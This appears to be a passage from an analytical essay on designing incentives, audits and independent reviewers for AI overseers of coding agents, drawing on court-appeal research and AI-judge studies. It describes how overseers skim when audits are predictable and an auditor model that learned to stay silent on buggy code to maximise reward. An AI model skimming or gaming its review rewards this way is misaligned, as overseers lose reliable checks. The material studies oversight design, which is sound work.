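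The American disability benefits system is a large, real example of one-sided appeals. Administrative law judges decide claims that state agencies have denied. Claimants can appeal if the judge also denies them, but they have no reason to appeal an award. In *The Bellmon Report* (1982), the Social Security Administration, which runs the programme, describes a check of 3,600 recent decisions. Its Appeals Council decided each case again without knowing the judge's decision. The judges had allowed 64% of the claims, and the Council allowed 48%. The Council denied 37% of the claims that the judges had allowed and allowed 21% of those that the judges had denied.

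Much of this gap could reflect different evidence rather than judges favouring the verdict that nobody appeals. The judges had met the claimants, while the Council had only the case files. When other judges decided some of the cases again without any information from the claimant's in-person appearance, the allowance rate fell from more than 60% to 46%.

### Auditing acceptances

The company can remove the tilt by auditing acceptances more often. If it audits half of them, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally likely to go to review, and the threshold falls to 50%. For an overseer that accepts 900 changes a day, this means 450 audits a day instead of 90. A cheaper solution is to require a larger stake on acceptances. With $20 at stake on a rejection and $100 on an acceptance, a wrong verdict costs the overseer $10 on average either way, and the company can keep auditing one acceptance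 in ten.

A 50% threshold isn't always the best target. If a mistaken acceptance does four times as much harm as a mistaken rejection, the company should want the overseer to reject anything that is more than 20% likely to be bad. The average penalty for a mistaken acceptance should then be four times that for a mistaken rejection.

Such a correction can go too far, as the Social Security Administration's own remedy did. In October 1981, the agency began reviewing awards by the judges who granted the most claims. At first it planned to review every award by judges who allowed 70% or more of claims, which put 106 judges under review, about 13% of the total. The judges' association sued. In *Ass'n of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), federal judge Joyce Hens Green found that the judges could reasonably have felt pressure to allow fewer claims. There was no evidence that any of them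 had consciously given in, but Green thought the pressure might have affected some close cases. She considered it fairer to review random samples of both awards and unappealed denials. The government still won the case, partly because it had already abandoned the targeting.

Random audits can delay decisions as well as take up the reviewer's time. GAO (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that random review delayed some disability awards, often by about a month and sometimes by several months. GAO's *Results of Required Reviews of Administrative Law Judge Decisions* reports that the agency forwarded for payment 91% of the 6,000 awards it reviewed in fiscal year 1985, so most of the delays affected awards that the agency went on to approve. A software company could release low-risk changes during an audit, but it would have to hold back any change that it couldn't easily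 reverse.

Audits also fail if the overseer can predict which verdicts will be audited and skim the rest. If it is 90% accurate when careful and 60% when not, as in the earlier example, audits of one verdict in ten would then show 90% accuracy when the true figure was 63%. The company should therefore choose its sample only after the overseer has submitted a verdict that it can no longer change, as in the protocol that Agarwal and colleagues propose.

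The Social Security Administration (2011) followed this order, selecting cases for review when the hearing office entered the decision in its computer system. But it excluded some types of case, including those of terminally ill claimants and those without fully electronic files. A judge could have known in advance that these cases would not be sampled.

A company that audits only doubtful verdicts will miss cases in which its AI judges are confident but wrong. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) rechecked only doubtful verdicts in a benchmark that planted errors in scientific papers. Three AI judges decided whether an AI reviewer had found each error. If they split or had low confidence, one of the three judged the case again, this time with the full paper. It confirmed the first majority 92.3% of the time, which is some reassurance about these verdicts. But the recheck never covered cases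 in which all three judges were confidently wrong. A small random audit of the unanimous verdicts might catch some of those mistakes.

### Paying someone to challenge acceptances

A third party can look for the mistaken acceptances that no losing party will report. According to Shavell, an outsider could do for other kinds of agent what appeals do for judges if the outsider can see what went wrong, can report it credibly, and has a motive to do so. In the password example, another AI model could inspect the code and show the reviewer that the old session still works. The company could motivate it by paying a reward for each successful challenge.

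Suppose 5% of accepted changes are flawed, a challenger detects 80% of the flaws in the changes it inspects, and each inspection costs $1. The challenger finds a flaw in one of every 25 changes on average, so the reward must be at least $25 to cover its costs. A forfeited stake of $41.67 could fund that reward, but a $20 stake couldn't. If only 1% of accepted changes are flawed, the minimum reward rises to $125. Better work makes searching for flaws less profitable, as it did for the auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' game.

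The bond discourages challenges based on guesswork. With a $25 reward and a $75 bond, a challenge is worth making only if the challenger is more than 75% sure that the reviewer will overturn the verdict. A larger bond would mean fewer wasted reviews, but it would also deter challengers with good but uncertain cases. The company must also prevent the coding agent's operator from planting flaws and collecting rewards for finding them. The arbitration service Kleros involves outsiders differently, by letting them help fund appeals.

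Challengers can even out the review rates for errors in the two verdicts if they find enough of the errors. In the earlier example, the company reviewed half of the wrong rejections but only a tenth of the wrong acceptances. To raise that tenth to half, challengers would have to find about 44% of the wrong acceptances that the random audits missed.

### Estimating the error rate from uneven reviews

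If some verdicts are more likely to be reviewed than others, the share that reviewers overturn is a poor estimate of how often the overseer is wrong. Statisticians correct for this with inverse-probability weighting, which weights each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of review. A case that had a 10% chance of review counts ten times, representing itself and nine similar cases that nobody reviewed.

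Suppose an overseer gives 1,000 verdicts. The company reviews all 40 rejections that the coding agent appeals and a random tenth of everything else:

| Group | Verdicts | Reviewed | Overturned | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed rejections | 40 | 40 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Other rejections | 60 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Acceptances | 900 | 90 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 136 | 26 | | 80 |

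Reviewers overturned 26 of the 136 verdicts they saw, or 19%, but the weighted estimate for all 1,000 verdicts is 8%. Of the 26 overturned verdicts, 20 were rejections, but an estimated three-quarters of the errors across all 1,000 verdicts were acceptances.

Each appealed rejection has a weight of one because it was certain to be reviewed, so it represents only itself. The coding agent chose which rejections to appeal, so they are a poor guide to the other 60. Large weights make the estimate sensitive to chance. If the audit had happened to include three flawed acceptances instead of six, the estimate for acceptances would have been 30 errors rather than 60. Weighting cannot correct for the omission of a group that has no chance of review, such as the cases that the Social Security Administration left out of its sample.

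The disability figures show how much disagreement a check of only one kind of decision can miss. A random check of denials alone would have put the Appeals Council's rate of disagreement with the judges at 21%. When awards and denials are weighted by their share of all decisions, the rate is 0.64 × 37% + 0.36 × 21%, or about 31%.

Even a properly weighted figure measures how often the reviewer disagrees with the overseer, which is not quite the same as how often the overseer is wrong. If the reviewer overturns wrong verdicts with probability a and right ones with probability b, and would overturn a share v of all verdicts, the overseer's true error rate is

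(v − b)/(a − b).

With v at 8%, a at 90% and b at 2%, the true error rate is about 6.8%. With b at 10%, as in the earlier examples, even an overseer that never made a mistake would have about 10% of its verdicts overturned, so the 8% in the table would be no evidence that the overseer had made any mistakes.

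## Who reviews, and when the review is independent

The examples so far assume that the reviewer overturns 90% of wrong verdicts (a) and 10% of right ones (b). To measure these rates, a company needs cases where it already knows the right verdict, or a standard it trusts more than the reviewer.

### What a verdict is measured against

Tests with a definite result are the easiest standard to apply. The company runs the coding agent's change on inputs with known outputs, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But tests cover only what someone thought of testing, and the password change passed all of them. A stronger judge might catch what the tests miss, but *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for checking claims in networks of AI agents, points out that the stronger judge's verdicts would need checking too.

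A written specification also helps. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without one can only check the code against itself. The password code is internally consistent, and it is wrong only because a reset should end every other session. A reviewer given that requirement in writing can check for it.

Human judgment is the usual fallback, but it is less reliable than it sounds. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested 18 AI models on 2,458 yes-or-no questions about whether AI work met a stated requirement. Two sets of human labels agreed on only 90.4% of the questions before the annotators resolved their differences. Measured against the final answers, humans scored 90.5 out of 100 on the work of coding agents, and the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7 and humans scored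 94.5. Stronger models have come out since, so human reviewers are no longer obviously a better standard than AI reviewers for questions like these.

Cheaper reviews can be less accurate, though. When a single request covered four or five requirements in a long coding transcript, every model tested did worse, often by ten points or more.

A company also can't assume that a and b stay the same from one kind of work to another. In the same study, GPT-5.4 was strict about code, often treating optional conditions as requirements, but lenient about research reports. Earlier experiments found AI judges too generous, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more, so instructions meant to raise a may also raise b.

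Asking the same model several times removes some of the randomness in its answers. Most of the gain came within three to five votes, and further votes couldn't correct errors the model made consistently.

### Planting cases with a known answer

A company can create its own standard by planting flaws and seeing who reports them. In *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010), the economist David Rahman worked out when this gives a monitor the right incentives. He starts with Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he still has no reason to count.

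Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

A second example puts numbers on this. Friday works, Robinson monitors him at a cost of $1, and the owner secretly tells Friday to work or to shirk. Suppose the owner says "work" nine times in ten. Robinson earns $1.11 for correctly reporting work and $10 for correctly reporting shirking, and nothing for a wrong report. If he watches Friday, he earns

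0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10 = $2

on average, or $1 after his costs. If he rests and always reports work, he earns 0.9 × $1.11, which is also $1. Always reporting shirking earns him $1 too. These payments make watching just worthwhile, and slightly larger ones would make it the better choice.

The contract needs several things to work:

- **Secrecy.** Robinson must not learn what the owner told Friday. Rahman admits that the basic contract fails if Friday tells him, so it offers little protection against collusion.
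- **Commitment.** The owner has to fix the payment rule and the instructions in advance, in a form that someone can verify later. Otherwise the owner could deny having planted anything.
- **Large payments.** The rarer the planted cases, the more each must pay. If the owner tells Friday to shirk only once in 100 times, the reward for catching him rises from $10 to $100.

Rahman lists many real arrangements of this type. The US airport security agency superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, people who pay for image-checking slip in images whose quality they already know.

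Rahman assumes that Friday does as he is told, so Robinson should never see shirking that the owner didn't order. That assumption fails in code review because a coding agent makes real mistakes. An overseer that found one in a change where the company had planted nothing would not be paid, even though it was right. The company should therefore apply the payment rule only to changes where it has established the correct verdict, and send rejections of other changes to a reviewer. It also has to remove every planted flaw before release.

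Planted cases can test reviewers as well as overseers. A company that puts 100 wrong verdicts and 100 right ones into a reviewer's queue can estimate a and b directly. But the estimate covers only the kinds of error the company thought to plant, and an AI reviewer may do better on artificial errors than on the overseer's real mistakes.

### Independence means different errors

A reviewer is independent of an overseer if it is no more likely to err on cases the overseer gets wrong than on other cases. A different name or developer doesn't guarantee this.

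Suppose the reviewer in the running example shares many of the overseer's blind spots, so that it catches half of the wrong verdicts instead of 90%. With a at 0.5 and b still at 0.1, the smallest stake that makes care worthwhile doubles from $41.67 to $83.33. If a falls to b, no stake is large enough.

The company would also underestimate how often the overseer is wrong. If a careful overseer is wrong 10% of the time, this reviewer overturns 14% of its verdicts. A company that still believed *a* was 90% would calculate from that 14% an error rate of only 5%.

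When the overseer and the reviewer get the same hard cases wrong, the stake can still prevent skimming, but the review can be useless as a measure of accuracy. Suppose an overseer gets 10% of cases wrong even when it reads carefully, because they are hard, and another 30% wrong when it skims. The stake needed to prevent skimming depends only on how often the reviewer catches the added mistakes. If the reviewer catches 90% of those and none of the hard ones, the minimum stake is still $41.67. The overseer will read carefully, but all its remaining errors will stand. Reviewers would overturn 9% of its verdicts, all of them correct verdicts, which is about what the company would expect if the overseer never made a mistake.

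*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models' mistakes are after allowing for chance. Two judges that are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity score κ is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

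For two equally accurate judges giving yes-or-no verdicts, κ equals the correlation between their errors. If both are wrong with probability ε, then

a = (1 − ε)(1 − κ) and b = ε(1 − κ),

so a − b = (1 − 2ε)(1 − κ). A κ of 0.5 halves the difference between a and b and doubles the stake. It also means that a reviewer which is right 90% of the time overall catches only 45% of the overseer's mistakes.

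### How far AI models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one public leaderboard, where random choice would have given 33%, and 42% among 349 models on another, where random choice would have given 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models with nothing obvious in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that models which failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

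These figures don't translate directly into a and b, because they describe which wrong answer two models choose when both fail. An accept-or-reject verdict can be wrong in only one way, so the relevant figure is how often both models fail on the same case.

Goel and colleagues tested more directly how this affects AI judges. Nine judge models marked other models' answers to hard questions without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, though the small Qwen had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama 51%. They also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

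Newer models show the same tendency. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Small open-weight models shared few errors with these three (a correlation of 0.07), but they were right only 66% of the time.

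We can use these figures in the running example to see what each kind of reviewer would be worth to an overseer that is right 92% of the time. To calculate the stakes, we assume that effort costs $1, the company reviews one verdict in ten, care raises accuracy by 30 percentage points, and the reviewer is equally likely to catch a mistake whether the overseer skimmed or worked carefully.

| Reviewer | Right overall | Error correlation with overseer | Wrong verdicts overturned | Right verdicts overturned | Minimum stake |
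|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate and independent | 92% | 0 | 92% | 8% | $40 |
| Another frontier model | 92% | 0.56 | 40% | 4% | $90 |
| Small open-weight model | 66% | 0.07 | 55% | 33% | $153 |

The small model catches more of the overseer's mistakes than the frontier model, but it also overturns a third of the correct verdicts, so it needs the largest stake. A company that chose its reviewer for independence alone would make a poor choice.

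Some evidence shows less overlap. In the test of 18 models, the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 20.6% on coding work and 16.1% on research reports. If overlap here means the share of all errors by either model that both made, models of similar accuracy with unrelated errors would overlap by about 7% on coding, so these models still shared more errors than chance would produce. By the same definition, the frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested would overlap by about 42%. The coding questions asked whether the work met one specific requirement, which may leave less room for shared misconceptions than a general judgment of which response is better. A company can't tell how much its reviewers' errors overlap without testing them on its own work.

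A larger panel helps less than the number of judges suggests. Hossain and colleagues found that, by one statistical measure, ten open-weight judges provided as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and the three frontier judges as much as 1.4. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting offered no way to tell which model was right.

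Using a different type of AI as the reviewer doesn't necessarily make the review independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised judging models. The general models made nearly all the same confident errors as one specialised model, even when they reasoned at length.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the most direct test of a second reviewer. It planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight outside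 model did no better than Opus reviewing its own work, and reviewing in a fresh session was not clearly better than reviewing in the original conversation. Song is the only author, and some records of the same-model reviews are incomplete, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### AI jurors on 99 disputes

Two reviewers can also disagree because they apply different standards, even if neither has made a mistake. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 real disputes between Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, and its customers. Human jurors on Kleros had already decided the cases. ChatGPT 5.5, given the same instructions as the jurors, ruled for the customer in 3 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the human result.

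The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 on 88 of the 99. Ten of the 11 changes favoured the company. In one, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant for years, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong sign of fraud. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim.

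If an overseer used Opus 4.7 to decide these cases and Opus 4.8 reviewed every verdict, the overseer would lose its stake on 10 of its 14 rulings for customers and on 1 of its 85 rulings for the company. It could avoid most of these losses by ruling for the company in close cases, and reading more carefully would help it much less.

Nobody established the right answers to the 99 disputes, so the test can't show which version judged better. Three people from Kleros, including its founder, wrote the article, and they recommend large panels of AI models, which resemble Kleros's own approach. Their advice to record the model and version behind each decision is still sensible. In a staking scheme, the company should also lock the reviewer's version and instructions before the overseer gives its verdict. Otherwise, an overseer that correctly followed the old standard could lose its stake because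 of an update.

### Debate before a weaker judge

When the reviewer is weaker than the AI whose work is in question, the company can have another AI point out possible flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic.

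The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. The score was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge can't do well by always accepting:

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
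| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct answers at almost the same rate as before. Having fewer mistaken acceptances is useful for staking because nobody appeals them.

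Elasky and colleagues trace the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the successful pairings, judges that reached the right verdict had nearly always worked through the problem. In the gpt-oss pairing, the share that did so fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the judge mostly summarised the disagreement. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because there were only five pairings, and the more capable models met both conditions while the less capable ones met neither.

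Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts, so a company could run one critique and skip the later rounds. Judges in the successful pairings ended up within about three points of the critic's score. A company with no reason to distrust the critic might do almost as well by using it as the reviewer. The experiment used only tasks with checkable answers, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the method works for less definite questions, such as whether a scientific experiment is well designed.

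### Bias and habit in reviewing courts

Courts have reviewed decisions for much longer, and researchers can compare reversals across hundreds of thousands of cases. In the US federal system, one trial judge decides a case, and a panel of three judges, assigned roughly at random, hears any appeal. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2025) studies more than 400,000 appeals from 1985 to 2020 and measures each judge's political affiliation by the party of the president who nominated them.

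Panels made up entirely of one party's nominees were 3.5 percentage points more likely to reverse a trial judge nominated by the other party. Panel make-up mattered most in published decisions after 2000, where the usual reversal rate was 37%. Three Democratic nominees were about 13 points more likely than three Republican nominees to reverse a Republican-nominated trial judge. For a Democratic-nominated trial judge, the gap between the two panels was less than half as large. Differences in legal philosophy could explain some of this, but the pattern was similar in cases with no obvious ideological content, so Cohen and Dehejia concluded that political affinity also plays a part.

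Reversals also vary with the trial judge's race. Sen (2014), in *Is Justice Really Blind?*, found that appeals courts reversed Black federal trial judges up to 10 percentage points more often than white ones between 2000 and 2012, a difference of about 2,800 reversals. The gap remained after controls for experience, education, professional ratings and the make-up of the appeals panel. Sen considers implicit bias among the reviewing judges a possible cause but doesn't claim to have proved it, because Black and white trial judges may also differ in ways the data don't capture.

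Taiwan temporarily promotes lower-court judges to its appeals courts, so appeals judges often review decisions by people they have worked with. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt or Deference?* (2025), a Stanford FSI talk by the legal scholar Yun-chien Chang, examines this familiarity in 84,335 civil decisions. *Learning or Networking?* (Lin and Chang, 2025), a related study of 2,591 appeals, found that reversal rates fell significantly when the appeal went to a former colleague of the judge under review. The data can't show whether former colleagues overlooked errors or other reviewers reversed too readily.

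A reviewer may also uphold verdicts out of habit. Appellants in the United States win less than 10% of the time overall, so a busy judge who always upheld the lower court would usually match the expected result. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, tested whether extra judges make reversals more common, using more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts. Each added judgeship was associated with a 0.5-percentage-point rise in the reversal rate, but the margin of error ran from a 0.3-point fall to a 1.3-point rise. Few courts had expanded by much, and the records were patchy, so the results neither confirm nor rule out an effect. An earlier study by Huang found fewer reversals in civil appeals after a surge of immigration cases. Howell reproduced this with Huang's data but not with the newer database.

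A reviewer who upholds verdicts out of habit would seriously damage a staking scheme. If the reviewer reads only half of the verdicts and automatically upholds the rest, a and b both fall by half and the minimum stake doubles to $83.33, as it does when the reviewer's errors correlate at 0.5 with the overseer's. The company can use planted cases to check whether its reviewers are reading the verdicts, and it may need to make the reviewers stake money too.

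### What a biased reviewer costs the overseer

An overseer whose verdict is unfairly reversed loses money, whereas a trial judge in the same position loses time and perhaps some reputation. The overseer loses the money even when nobody has bribed the reviewer and the reviewer's bias is unconscious.

Suppose the reviewer distrusts one overseer and overturns 20% of its correct verdicts, compared with 10% for everyone else, while catching the usual 90% of wrong ones. With a stake of $41.67, this raises the overseer's average loss when it is careful from 75 cents to $1.13 per verdict. Being careful now saves it only 88 cents per verdict, less than the $1 that care costs. The biased reviews would therefore give an honest overseer a reason to start skimming, and its later mistakes would seem to justify the reviewer's distrust.

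Alternatively, the reviewer might be harsher and overturn 10 percentage points more of this overseer's verdicts, whether right or wrong. The overseer would still profit from taking care, because the difference between a and b hasn't changed. But its average loss would rise to $1.17 per verdict, and a fee of $1.75 would no longer cover its costs. A company that paid everyone the same fee would tend to lose the overseers that its reviewers disliked, however accurate they were.

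The company can test for this by sending reviewers the same verdicts under different overseers' names, or it can hide the names. Hiding them wouldn't have helped the overseer in the Lemon disputes, because its losses depended on which side it had ruled for, and the reviewer has to see the ruling.

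## Training AI auditors with penalties for missed errors

A fine can affect an AI overseer only through its operator, but a developer can penalise the model directly during training. Agarwal and colleagues trained their solver and auditor this way. The solver can answer or abstain, and the auditor, which acts as the overseer, can flag an answer as wrong or stay silent. Each model's reward depends on what both models do, so the rewards can differ between an error the auditor catches and one it misses.

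### Why a bigger penalty can mean fewer audits

The simplest version of the game leaves out abstention. The solver gives either a good answer or a misleading one, and the auditor decides whether to send it to a judge who is always right. Agarwal and colleagues assume that misleading answers give the solver an extra gain, because earlier training often favours answers that merely sound right.

Suppose this gain is 0.3 points, and when an audit exposes a misleading answer, the solver scores 1.5 points less than it would have for a good answer (the penalty gap). Misleading answers then raise the solver's average score only if the auditor checks fewer than 20% of answers, since 0.3/1.5 = 0.2.

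The auditor earns 1 point for catching a misleading answer, loses 0.6 for a false alarm, and pays 0.2 for every audit. If a share q of the answers is good, an audit brings in

(1 − q) − 0.6q − 0.2 = 0.8 − 1.6q

points on average. Auditing pays only while fewer than 50% of the answers are good.

The game balances where both models are indifferent, with 50% good answers and a 20% audit rate. If the solver gave more good answers than that, the auditor would stop auditing, and misleading answers would pay again. If it gave fewer, the auditor would audit everything, and misleading answers would stop paying. So the audit rate depends only on the solver's payoffs, and the share of good answers only on the auditor's:

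good answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

| Change to the example | Good answers | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Penalty gap doubled to 3 | 50% | 10% |
| Gain from misleading doubled to 0.6 | 50% | 40% |
| Catch reward doubled to 2 | 69% | 20% |
| False-alarm cost halved to 0.3 | 62% | 20% |
| Audit cost halved to 0.1 | 56% | 20% |

Doubling the penalty gap raises the share of answers that are misleading and unaudited from 40% to 45%, because the solver misleads as often as before while the auditor checks half as often.

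The models would circle instead of moving straight from one balance point to the other. Just after the gap doubles, the auditor still audits 20% of answers, so the solver loses 0.6 points on average for a misleading answer and gains only 0.3. The solver therefore improves. Once 60% of its answers are good, the auditor loses 0.16 points per audit, so it audits less, and the solver's errors return when the audit rate falls below 10%. To counter this circling, Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards as training goes on.

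If the judge makes mistakes, more answers have to be audited to deter the solver. With a judge that condemns 90% of misleading answers and 10% of good ones, the audit rate has to be 25% rather than 20%. Very large rewards for catches also become a problem. At these error rates, an auditor that earned more than 7.4 points per catch would gain by flagging everything, even if every answer were good, because the judge would wrongly confirm one flag in ten.

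### People in inspection games

Economists and political scientists studied such games, called inspection games, long before anyone applied them to AI. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced a laboratory experiment to test the odd prediction that harsher punishment reduces inspection and leaves crime unchanged.

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments with 196 people. Participants earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Two members of each group could steal from each other, and the other two could each inspect one of them. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check for a theft and received 10 if there had been one. The fine for a detected theft was 6 points in half of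 the rounds and 25 in the other half, and the two experiments used these fines in opposite orders.

The higher fine reduced both inspection and theft, and theft responded more strongly. If everyone had played the balance point, the inspection rate would have fallen from 83% to 20% and the theft rate would have stayed at 50%. Compared with those predictions, people inspected less and stole more when the fine was low, and did the opposite when it was high.

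Penalties did deter theft in these experiments, although the inspectors also checked less often. The prediction requires each side to work out the other's payoffs and respond exactly. Rauhut and Junker used simulations to argue that limited learning and somewhat random decisions could explain the pattern. AI training also changes behaviour gradually, so trained models may not follow the formula either. Agarwal and colleagues cite the laboratory results as a reason to judge a reward scheme by how the models behave. One important difference is that the inspectors in these experiments, unlike staked overseers, lost nothing when they missed a theft.

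### The coding experiment

For the main experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight coding model, as both solver and auditor, and trained separate adjustments for each role. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote Python code or abstained. The auditor received the problem and the code, and either wrote one test meant to make the code fail or submitted nothing. The researchers then ran the auditor's test and a set of trusted tests, so they always knew whether the code was right and whether the auditor had exposed a bug.

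Training ran for 80 rounds on 3,609 problems. In each round, the solver trained for 75 steps while the auditor stayed fixed, and then the auditor trained for 75 steps with the solver fixed. A controller chose each round's rewards from eight profiles. It favoured profiles that had recently produced good results on held-out problems, but kept trying those whose effects were still uncertain.

The controller scored results on a separate scale that represents what the developer wants. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1, a caught error 0.5, an abstention 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1.

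Before training, 61.9% of all samples on the held-out problems were attempted answers that were wrong. Training with adaptive rewards reduced this to 28.6%. The figure was 59.8% with the default profile used throughout, 60.8% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and 62.2% when only the solver was trained. The adaptive result is 52% lower than the best of these alternatives. Elad Hazan, one of the paper's four authors, gives about 32% for this comparison in the post *alignment as equilibrium design*, but the paper reports 32% as the reduction on a different benchmark.

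Each variant was trained only once. The published error margins account for the choice of problems but not for variation between training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Most of the improvement seems to come from declining hard problems rather than writing better code. When Agarwal and colleagues prevented the trained solver from abstaining, 58% of its answers were wrong, not far below the 61.9% at the start. The comparison is rough because the two rates have slightly different denominators. The solver did choose sensibly what to decline, since its forced answers failed 86% of the time on problems where it would normally have abstained.

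The same pattern was clearer on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems. The adaptively trained solver gave wrong answers to 56.8% of 400 problems, compared with 84.0% for the solver trained with fixed 0-or-1 rewards. When forced to answer every problem, it got 85% wrong, about the same as the untrained model, and 99% of the answers it would normally have withheld were wrong.

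Yet its overall value on LiveCodeBench was lower than the untrained model's, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to how often it abstained. The scoring scale is part of the reason. An abstention scores 0.1 and a caught error scores 0.5, so if the auditor catches more than about 73% of errors, an attempt that is certain to be wrong scores better on average than abstaining. A developer who considers a wrong answer worse than no answer, even when the error is caught, would need a different scale.

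It is also unclear how much the controller helped. It used each profile 8 to 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, so it never found a clearly better one. Perhaps changing the rewards regularly was enough, but Agarwal and colleagues report no run that picked profiles at random, which would have tested this. In single runs with about the same total training, fewer and longer rounds worked better than many short ones, so a developer who changes the rewards should probably give the models time to adapt.

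To separate the two models' contributions, Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training. Averaged over all auditors, the value rose from 0.05 with the untrained solver to 0.24 with the final one. Averaged over all solvers, it rose from 0.04 with the untrained auditor to 0.20 with the auditor from round 22, then fell to 0.17 with the final one. The auditor learned most of what it contributed in roughly the first quarter of training. In a separate training run, a 3-billion-parameter auditor paired with the 7-billion-parameter solver reached a value of 0.17, which is modest evidence that a weaker overseer can take part in such a scheme.

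### The auditor that stopped reporting errors

The run that kept the default rewards throughout failed in an instructive way. In a check at round 46, the auditor stayed silent 99.7% of the time. Its rewards, in points, were:

| Auditor's action | Code is correct | Code is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | +0.05 | 0 |
| Writes a test that the code passes | 0 | −0.15 |
| Writes a test that the code fails | −1 | +1 |
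| Writes an invalid test | −2 | −2 |

Staying silent about a wrong answer cost nothing, while trying to expose the error could lose points in three ways. Suppose 40% of the answers are correct, and the auditor's tests expose 30% of the bugs but also wrongly fail 30% of the correct answers. Writing a test every time earns

0.6 × (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.15) − 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 = −0.003

points on average, and silence earns 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The auditor does better by never looking for bugs, even though most of the answers are wrong.

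In this example, a penalty of just 0.04 points for failing to flag a wrong answer would make testing the better choice for the auditor. If one test in twenty were invalid, the penalty would have to be about 0.2 points.

The small penalty for silence and the large penalty for a bad test could have made the auditor go silent even if the solver hadn't improved. Agarwal and colleagues see the silence as a case of their general problem, in which better work removes the reason to check, but that can't be the whole explanation because about 60% of the samples on held-out problems were still wrong at the end of this run.

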